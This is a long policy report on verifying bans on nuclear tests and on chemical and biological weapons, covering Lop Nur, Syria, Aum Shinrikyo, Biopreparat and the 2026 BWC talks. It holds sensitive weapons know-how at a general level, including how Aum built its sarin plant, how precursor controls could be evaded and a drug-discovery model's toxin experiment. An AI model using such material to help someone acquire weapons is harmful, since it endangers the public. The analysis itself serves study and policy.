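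The researchers released harmless amounts of tracers with the blast and measured the explosion with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, air samplers and weather instruments. They will use the data to check models and refine the algorithms that analyse signals from suspected tests. Using several kinds of sensor makes sense after a dispute that rests largely on one seismic station. But an instrument in a Nevada tunnel is much closer to the explosion than any foreign station would be to a secret test, so detection may improve less in practice than the experiment suggests.

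The experiment may help analysts reinterpret the recordings from 2020, but it cannot show what happened then, because it adds nothing to the data collected at the time.

### Why inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur

The treaty's drafters expected some signals to remain ambiguous. The monitoring network can flag a possible nuclear test, but final confirmation has to come from evidence on the ground, according to the CTBTO (2025). A member state could request an on-site inspection, which the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). But states can use this procedure only once the treaty is in force.

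For that to happen, 44 named states must ratify the treaty, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China, the accuser and the accused in the Lop Nur dispute, are therefore both holding up the inspections that might resolve it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about verifying a ban in Russia and China. The vote helped to block inspections that could have reduced those doubts. In Iran, by contrast, IAEA inspectors have an agreement in force that they can invoke.

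The CTBTO practises for inspections it cannot yet carry out. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, it held an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts and some 150 tonnes of equipment. Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). CTBTO head Robert Floyd said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

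Even an on-site inspection would have limits. The treaty restricts the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, according to Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. A square of that area is about 32 km on each side, too small to contain both locations the CTBTO gave for June 2020. Some of the radioactive gases that best indicate a nuclear test also decay within weeks or months, so inspectors would need to arrive soon after the event, but the United States made its accusation more than five and a half years later.

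States could agree to visits without waiting for the treaty. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to work out voluntary checks at their test sites, and Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits. The Biden administration invited observers from the other main nuclear powers to Nevada, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

### How much doubt is tolerable

Both numbers in the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Seven inspections would have given more assurance than three, but neither number could have guaranteed that every suspicious tremor was an earthquake.

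Whether the 500-tonne threshold is low enough is a similar judgement. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, so there will always be some forbidden tests that the network cannot identify. How much these tests matter depends on what a state could learn from them. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions below 100 tons could still be useful for safety tests and for developing some low-yield weapons. A government that worries about such gains will find the present network inadequate, while one that mainly fears large new warheads has more reason to be satisfied.

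### Can simulation replace testing?

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relies on supercomputer simulations and on experiments, including some that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists still need records from real tests to check the simulations. SWP counts 1,054 American tests, 715 Soviet ones and only 45 Chinese ones, and says China's instruments were poorer. The United States can therefore do without new tests most easily, and Russia also has a large archive. China has more to gain from each new test, which gives it a possible motive but does not show that it conducted one.

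AI could speed up simulations and find patterns in old test data, but it cannot supply measurements that a country never made. It will probably help countries with large archives of test data most. A new nuclear state would have no such data, but might not need any for a basic weapon, since the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design. The test-ban network is therefore more likely to detect a state developing advanced warheads than one building a first, simple bomb.

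## Chemical weapons: Aum Shinrikyo and the inspection system built for states

The ingredients of chemical weapons come from the same industry that makes pesticides, plastics and medicines, often with the same equipment, so inspectors who find a chemical plant still have to establish what its owner intends to use it for. Unlike nuclear weapons, chemical weapons need no uranium or plutonium, and testing them does not cause tremors that can be detected in other countries.

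The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. A few states, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, are not parties to it. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### What the treaty bans and what inspectors check

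The treaty's ban covers far more chemicals than its inspections do. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone holds it for a hostile purpose, whether or not it is on one of the treaty's lists. Peaceful owners must also hold types and quantities that fit their stated purpose, so a warehouse full of a chemical that laboratories use by the gram would need an explanation. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* gives the example of chlorine, which is on none of the lists. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but using it to harm people is illegal.

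The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare each year and which plants inspectors visit.

| Category | What it contains | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons agents and close ingredients with very few peaceful uses | A state may hold one tonne at most, for purposes such as medical or protective research |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | Declaration and inspection above limits that vary by chemical |
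| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, some of which armies have used as weapons | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |
| Other plants | Plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Inspection above 200 tonnes a year |

In a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections, at plants chosen from several thousand that governments have declared. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the government's declaration and look for signs that the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemicals.

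Inspectors can also take samples. A portable instrument compares the chemicals in a sample with a reference library. To protect a company's other secrets, inspectors can set the software to report only the chemicals relevant to the treaty. If a sample leaves the country, at least two approved laboratories analyse it separately.

The treaty provides for challenge inspections of sites that a government has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour. In a challenge inspection, the accused government can still protect unrelated secrets, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country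 to let them inside the site's perimeter.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. An inspection that found nothing would also help a guilty government claim innocence. These are understandable reasons for caution, but each year without a request makes a first request look more hostile.

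### Declared stockpiles, and Syria

The inspectors' greatest success is the destruction of every stockpile that a member state declared. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents over 26 years. Stockpiles that large are hard to hide, but their owners had also told the inspectors what they had and where it was.

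Syria did not fully disclose its chemical weapons programme to inspectors. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria joined the treaty within weeks, under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014, and the OPCW has confirmed that all 27 facilities were destroyed.

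Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. Some attacks used sarin, which Syria was no longer supposed to have, and others used chlorine. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Removing a stockpile could not prevent a chlorine attack, because any country that treats its water needs chlorine.

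Inspectors soon realised that the declaration was wrong. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, lists 26 problems that inspectors have raised with Syria since 2014. They had resolved seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, but this did not give inspectors access to the missing weapons. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's head, later spoke of "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

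After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors travel, meet former weapons experts and copy documents. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of them and collected 19 samples. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

Even with better access for inspectors, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria had already reported them, and its army opened an investigation. In March 2026, security threats forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks.

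When inspectors returned in May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta. Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that it was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July.

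The search continues, and in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to a Syrian state news agency report on a speech by the OPCW's current head, Sabrina Dallafior (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Koblentz warns that money may become an obstacle because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

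Syria's hidden programme therefore had a large physical footprint throughout the years when inspectors could not find it. Their samples and document checks showed that the government was lying, but finding the weapons required a change of government.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the signs before March 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a group much smaller than a state, also made nerve agent. It was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, with roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and wealth that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It recruited science graduates, including the chemist who led its work on sarin.

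The chemical programme cost about $30 million, by a common estimate. Aum bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies and built a three-storey plant at its compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. It planned to make some 70 tonnes of sarin there. The plant never worked as intended, and leaks and accidents injured members. Aum made sarin only in far smaller batches.

This activity left signs. In September 1993, Australian customs officers found mislabelled chemicals in the luggage of Asahara's party, and a court fined two members. In July 1994, villagers in Kamikuishiki complained of foul smells from the compound, and plants nearby withered. Police later took soil samples, and in November a laboratory found residues that pointed to sarin.

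By then Aum had killed people with sarin. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released it in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the movement. Eight people died, one of them after fourteen years in a coma. Laboratories identified the poison within days, but the police failed to trace the attack to Aum. They suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured.

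The soil results could have corrected that mistake, but several things slowed the police:

- Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan.
- Each prefecture had its own police force. Matsumoto and Kamikuishiki lay in different prefectures, and a third force was handling the disappearance in 1989 of a lawyer who had opposed Aum. Members of the movement had murdered him, his wife and their baby son.
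- Aum had legal status as a religious organisation, and it answered scrutiny with lawsuits and complaints of persecution.
- Officers had little equipment or training for a raid on a site that might contain nerve agent.

On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the soil findings. Aum then got rid of most of its sarin and disguised the production building. In late February its members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, which gave the Tokyo police a case of their own, and the police planned a raid on the movement for 22 March. Aum expected a raid, and on 20 March its members released hastily made, impure sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

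The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Even if it had been, OPCW inspectors would have had little reason to visit Kamikuishiki, because they work from government declarations and Aum would have declared nothing. The treaty would have helped by obliging Japan to make producing chemical weapons a crime. Japan passed a law against sarin in April 1995, a month after the attack. If such a law had existed in November 1994, the soil samples alone might have justified a search.

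Even Aum's fairly small programme produced a smell, dead plants and contaminated soil months before the subway attack, which is encouraging for physical monitoring, though the case gives less reason to expect that anyone will act quickly on such signs. Aum was also easier to detect than most terrorist groups would be, because few have had as much money, land or staff, and a group that wanted only a small amount of poison would not need a three-storey plant.

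### Watching the sale of ingredients

Precursors, the chemicals from which others are made, can reveal a programme earlier. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s exposed how much of its supply had come from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to compare their export controls. This became the Australia Group, which now has more than forty members, including the European Union.

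The Australia Group works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with shared lists that each member enforces through its own export licences. The lists cover chemical precursors, equipment for chemical plants, and biological items. Before approving a sale, a member should consult any government that has refused essentially the same one. Exporters must also seek a licence for unlisted goods if they know, or their government tells them, that the buyer may want the goods for a weapon.

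The Convention also bars members from selling Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty, with narrow exceptions, and requires them to obtain assurances about the use and final destination of Schedule 3 chemicals sold to those states. Domestic rules vary more. Some governments require sellers to check customers or report suspicious orders. The United States also had a programme that required sites holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to protect them against theft and attack, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

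These controls are much better at catching large quantities than small ones. An army preparing for war needs many tonnes of agent, so it has to place bulk orders, build storage and move heavy loads. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of one precursor in the 1980s. The sales left enough evidence for a Dutch court to convict him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, but Iraq had used the weapons long before then.

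A terrorist group needs far less, and an assassin needs even less. The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack, which Britain blames on Russian military intelligence, fitted inside a perfume bottle. A small purchase can look like any laboratory's order, and treaty limits measured in tonnes do not help identify it. A seller may still notice that the customer has no laboratory, no trade history or no plausible use for the product. For small orders, the seller's knowledge of the buyer therefore matters more than the quantity.

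### Does AI lower the bar?

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had taken a model they used to look for new medicines and had it propose toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many molecules that were new to the researchers. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. They had prepared the experiment for a Swiss conference on how new science affects arms control, and described it as a warning to their own profession.

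The experiment showed that one kind of design work had become quick and cheap. It did not show that the new molecules would be as deadly as the model predicted, or that anyone could make, store and use them. Existing nerve agents were already lethal enough for Aum, which began having difficulty when it tried to produce one.

In the opinion article *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) makes a broader case for concern. Police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, a plant poison, but he knows of no publicly documented attempt by an amateur to make a nerve agent in more than two decades. He credits controls on precursors, which keep the key ingredients scarce and closely watched. He fears that AI will help people find alternatives that no control list covers. Chatbots also let people use specialist chemistry software they could not have operated alone, and the answers to a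 series of innocent-looking questions can add up to dangerous advice.

Jogalekar also thinks the treaty's lists change too slowly. Novichok, the family of nerve agents involved in the Salisbury attack, was added 27 months later. He wants regulators to judge chemicals by their effects on the body as well as by their structure, and to use AI to anticipate new threats.

The delay weakens the controls around the ban more than the ban itself. Novichok was already illegal as a weapon in 2018, because the treaty covers any toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose. But customs officers need a list to know which shipments to stop, and companies need one to know which orders to question. Inspectors' instruments also cannot match a new molecule that is missing from their reference library. A clever choice of ingredients would therefore get past these controls.

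Bajema and Zarka expect AI to bring only "incremental gains" for chemical weapons. They accept that it could help with design and with evading export controls, but argue that an attacker must still obtain enough precursors and handle dangerous substances without having an accident or being discovered. Making a stable product and releasing it effectively also takes practical skill and experiments.

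Aum's history mostly supports Bajema and Zarka. The group had years, millions of dollars and qualified chemists, yet it injured its own members and never got its large plant to work. Lack of information was not its main problem. Better advice might still have solved some of its difficulties, and AI advice has improved since Bajema and Zarka wrote. The subway attack injured thousands even though the sarin was of poor quality, so amateurs can do great harm without matching an army's weapons.

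The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jogalekar calls the danger "marginally but consequentially more probable" and does not predict a wave of basement laboratories. The main question is whether precursor controls will hold. If a capable AI system can reliably steer a beginner to ingredients that sellers do not watch, the strongest existing barrier weakens, and the risks of handling the material matter more. If the alternatives are also hard to buy or work with, AI will mainly save time for people who already know what they are doing. No public case has settled the question yet, and the absence of known attempts is weak evidence of how many people would try if the work became easier.

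### The inspectorate's own work on AI

The OPCW began looking for ways to use AI before it had a full account of the dangers. In July 2024 it launched a research competition with a budget of €260,000. It suggested projects such as analysing documents for emerging threats, searching chemical data for forensic clues and checking reports of chemical attacks against public information (OPCW, 2024). That October, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on the opportunities and risks of AI for the Convention (OPCW, 2025).

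A temporary working group of scientists then spent 2025 studying the subject. The group considered questions such as what AI makes newly possible and which signs might reveal misuse, according to slides the OPCW (2026) published the following April. One of its four subgroups covered the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals. The others covered the reliability and protection of data, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March. In June the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul to AI for the first time, according to *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (Indian Chemical News, 2026).

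In early 2026 Syrian authorities gave inspectors 37 boxes of papers, three of which together held more than 7,500 pages. Document-analysis software that links names, purchases and places across these papers might help inspectors decide which of the roughly 100 suspected sites to visit first. Inspectors would need to check the results carefully, because a false match could send a team to the wrong place in a country where travel is still dangerous.

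Such tools will help less against a group like Aum, which does not share its documents and is not accountable to the OPCW. Finding it would still depend on a supplier who questions an order, a neighbour who reports a smell, and police with the legal power to investigate both.

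## Biological weapons programmes: a treaty without inspectors, and outbreaks as evidence

Biological weapons spread disease using living organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or the poisons that some organisms produce. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

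### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation the government set up in the early 1970s. Its official purpose was to develop vaccines and medicines, and some of its institutes did this work. By common estimates, Biopreparat, the military laboratories and the institutes working on crop and livestock diseases together employed as many as 60,000 people in the 1980s.

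American analysts suspected several military sites from satellite images, but Western governments did not grasp the size of the civilian side until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne particles, which their hosts described as equipment for defensive research. In 1992, seventeen years after the ban took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the weapons work had continued. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States the same year and supplied much of the detail.

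An accident had provided a clue long before. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that normally affects livestock. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Rumours reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked whether a military laboratory in the city had caused the outbreak.

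The meat story was plausible, because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in the 1980s and convinced some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1992 Russia let Meselson and several colleagues visit. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

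The outbreak was visible almost at once, but outsiders needed thirteen years and the host government's permission to establish its cause. Even if they had established it quickly, they would have found only one laboratory, because the pattern of deaths did not point to Biopreparat's other sites.

### Why such a large programme could stay hidden

The Soviet programme had a huge physical footprint, but most of it looked like a pharmaceutical industry. Its fermenters could have belonged to any vaccine maker, and a laboratory that studies dangerous germs needs the same sealed rooms and air filters whether its work is peaceful or hostile. A government may not need a stockpile, because it can keep small samples of an organism and grow more later. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material is missing, but there is no real equivalent for organisms, because they multiply.

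Iraq also disguised its biological programme as ordinary industry. After the 1991 Gulf War, it told UN inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors had far more power than any arms control treaty provides, yet they needed four years to disprove this claim. Their breakthrough came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported many tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and inspectors had the plant demolished the following year.

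The Iraqi case shows that inspectors can uncover a biological programme if they can visit repeatedly, question staff and compare the answers with suppliers' records. Small efforts may be harder to detect. Around 2000, in an exercise called Project Bacchus, the US Defense Department had a team build a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether the purchases or the plant would attract attention. The team grew a harmless bacterium there without anyone raising an alarm.

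### What the treaty has in place of inspection

The convention's members try to reassure one another with annual reports called confidence-building measures. The reports list high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons work. States agreed in the 1980s to submit these reports, but no one checks them. The Soviet Union submitted them while Biopreparat was still running.

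According to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 136 of the 189 member states had submitted at least one report since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year, and 35 had never submitted one. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of staff and poor coordination between ministries, so a missing report is weak evidence that a government has something to hide.

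A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can call a meeting of the treaty's members or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine, which both countries denied. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation had little support, but there was no inspectorate to examine it and clear the accused.

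The UN Secretary-General has a separate power, granted by the General Assembly in 1987, to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at any member state's request. Governments nominate experts and laboratories that can help at short notice. An inquiry doesn't need a Security Council vote, so a permanent member cannot veto it. A UN team used this mechanism to confirm the sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013, but no Secretary-General has yet used it for a suspected biological attack. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so governments could not have invoked it against Biopreparat's laboratories. In practice, investigators also need the consent of the government whose territory they want to visit.

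### The verification protocol of 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a legally binding addition to it. The chair's 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes and certain other facilities. It would also have created an inspectorate in The Hague, which would have made routine visits to declared sites and could have investigated a suspected violation anywhere.

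The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory could pass as a legitimate one, and that they would expose American biological defence work and companies' secrets. Drug companies had raised the concern about secrecy for years. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

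Supporters of the protocol wanted an official list of facilities, which would have made an undeclared one suspicious in itself, and a right to ask questions on site. They did not expect inspectors to prove any country innocent, but a cheating country would have had to keep a false story consistent for years, which Iraq failed to do. However, Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and inspectors under the protocol would have had much less time and freedom than the UN team had in Iraq. Both sides had a reasonable case, and the American objections also fit Vaynman and Volpe's view that modern biotechnology belongs in the "dead zone" for arms control.

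### The talks at the end of 2026

Members did not return to the subject formally until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate includes verification, and it too decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer, describes the group's meeting in August. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report's text, either formally or in informal talks. This agreement is provisional, because no state has to stand by any paragraph unless the whole report is adopted. On the first day, several delegations had refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private.

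The draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss verification, but it would not create inspectors. In August the Netherlands, which was leading the small-group talks on verification, won agreement on most of the topics the working group would cover. They include prohibited activities, the types and quantities of biological agents, and equipment and means of delivery, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Delegates still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had raised questions about.

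Other parts of the package are more modest. An earlier version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), proposed training for officials who prepare the annual reports, a review of the report forms every five years, and a place to share lessons from voluntary transparency exercises. It noted that such exercises do not replace verification. The package would also create one body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation between richer and poorer members.

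The hardest dispute is over trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, says this question was still deeply contested after the August meeting. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions.

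The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that a review conference could adopt it in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The next review conference after that is not due until 2032. In August the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

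### Could AI check compliance?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Smith and colleagues write that such a system could compare a country's annual reports with scientific papers, satellite images and other public information, and flag discrepancies for people to examine.

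They consider the idea largely untested and see serious obstacles. The data are incomplete, and peaceful and hostile research often look the same in them. The convention also has no body to receive a computer's findings and no agreed procedure by which an accused state could contest them. If many honest governments submit patchy reports because they lack staff, software that looks for inconsistencies will flag many of them.

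AI may be more useful to national regulators. Many laboratories now keep digital records of who enters, which samples leave the freezer and how equipment is running. Software could flag unusual patterns for an inspector, such as frequent withdrawals of one sample. Drug manufacturers already use similar tools to spot faults. Such software could help a government catch a rogue employee, but it would do little about a government's own programme, because the government would control the records.

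AI companies can also see some of what their users ask. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed several blocked attempts to use its model Claude for what looked like biological weapons research, including work on grant applications and on bird flu variants that might spread to mammals. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can have legitimate medical purposes. A company reading users' questions therefore faces much the same ambiguity as an inspector looking at a fermenter. It also can't see what someone asks a downloaded model on a private computer.

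### Whether a new agreement is realistic

In his speech on 7 December, Guterres said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, add that AI safety work concentrates on lone terrorists making a pandemic virus, and neglects states and organised groups. Safeguards in a commercial chatbot would matter little to a state with its own scientists and models, so rules for companies cannot replace rules for governments. In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* called on the American and Chinese presidents themselves to start addressing AI and biological weapons.

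In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on this subject as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that governments must first share a sense of danger, as the superpowers did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they need to act on it. Lewis sees neither condition today. China appears to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing AI development, and Russia's views are unclear. Each extra participant makes agreement harder, yet a deal without China would be worth little. China might also join talks mainly to slow American progress.

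Lewis also doubts that an agreement would achieve much. Controls broad enough to catch weapons work would burden peaceful industry, and earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries. Lewis thinks that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

Lewis's political argument is strong, and the slow progress in Geneva supports it, but the historical argument is weaker. Lewis names a salad bar and a subway car as the only places where anyone has used a biological weapon, but the attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon. Lewis also leaves out Japan's germ attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the danger of infecting one's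 own side does not deter every attacker equally. Lewis's example of mistaken evidence, the American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, shows how badly a government can misread a soil sample, but it also concerned suspected chemical weapons.

Lewis argues mainly against a new treaty on AI, but accepts that governments should ask how existing agreements need to be supplemented. The measures under discussion in Geneva are small enough to count as supplements. They would give the convention's members more information, but a government that wanted to cheat would still face no inspection.

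### Controls on equipment

Export controls are one of the few routine checks on biological equipment. The Australia Group's lists cover dangerous organisms and the equipment for growing and handling them, including larger fermenters, freeze-dryers, high-containment laboratory gear and chambers for aerosol tests. The controls work best against a buyer who needs a large plant and cannot build the machines domestically. Small fermenters are common, and used equipment is often resold. Companies and licensing offices have begun to use AI to work out which goods the lists cover, but Smith and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots often make mistakes, both flagging harmless items and missing controlled ones. A licensing officer still has to judge what the customer wants the equipment for.

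### How many people fall ill before anyone notices

If declarations, intelligence and export controls all miss a programme, the first sign of it may be people falling ill. Detecting an outbreak is a poor substitute for finding the laboratory, because the harm has already begun. But detecting it early can still save many lives, especially if the disease is contagious.

Doctors and laboratories detect most outbreaks by noticing and reporting unusual illness, which is called clinical surveillance. In October 2001 a doctor in Florida recognised anthrax bacteria in a patient's spinal fluid, which alerted the authorities to the letter attacks. The method depends on someone ordering the right test, and it is slow when early symptoms resemble flu. It also misses everyone who is infected but not yet ill.

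Liu and colleagues, in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (2023), modelled how much sooner other methods might detect an outbreak. They estimated that about 3,400 people in Wuhan had caught COVID-19 by the time the authorities discovered the outbreak. Systematic testing of hospital patients would have found it roughly three days earlier, at about 2,300 cases. Monitoring the city's wastewater would not have found it any sooner, and testing air travellers did not speed up detection in most of the simulated outbreaks.

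These results depend on the disease and the place. Wastewater monitoring detects genetic material that infected people, including those who feel well, shed into the sewers. In the model, it helped more in small sewer systems, where waste from fewer uninfected people dilutes the signal, and for infections such as polio, which cause no obvious illness in most people. In 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis.

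The London scientists knew which virus they were looking for. To find an unexpected one, a laboratory has to sequence everything in the sample, which means reading the genetic code of millions of fragments, most of them from harmless bacteria. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection* (Grimm et al., 2023) estimated what share of the fragments would come from the COVID-19 virus in a week when 1% of the population caught it. The estimates ranged from about one in 4 million to about one in 2.6 billion, depending on which earlier study supplied the data.

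That range has a large effect on the cost. Suppose analysts want to see 100 fragments of the virus, each about 300 genetic letters long, and pay $2 per billion letters, the price Illumina, a manufacturer, advertised for its largest machines in 2023. Sequencing one sample would cost about $250 at the favourable end of the range and nearly $160,000 at the other, excluding staff and sample preparation. Laboratories can cut the cost by picking out known viruses. In the study, this was 24 to 29 times cheaper for a system designed to catch a COVID-like virus before it had infected one person in 10,000, but it may make the system worse at finding an unexpected virus.

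Traveller sampling looks for diseases arriving from abroad. Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has collected nasal swabs from volunteers at airports and tested them in batches, and has also sampled aircraft wastewater. Early on, the programme found the first US case of one Omicron variant of COVID-19 and the first North American case of another. Both were new versions of a virus for which a test already existed. The method also provides little information about outbreaks that start at home, and it covers only countries whose residents fly to participating airports.

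Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the aim after a release is to treat people before symptoms appear. In 2003 the United States began installing air samplers in more than 30 cities under the BioWatch programme, at a cost of roughly $80 million a year. Technicians collect the filters and test them for a short list of organisms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none of which came from an attack. Several of these organisms, or their close relatives, live naturally in soil. So many false alarms make it harder for a mayor to decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

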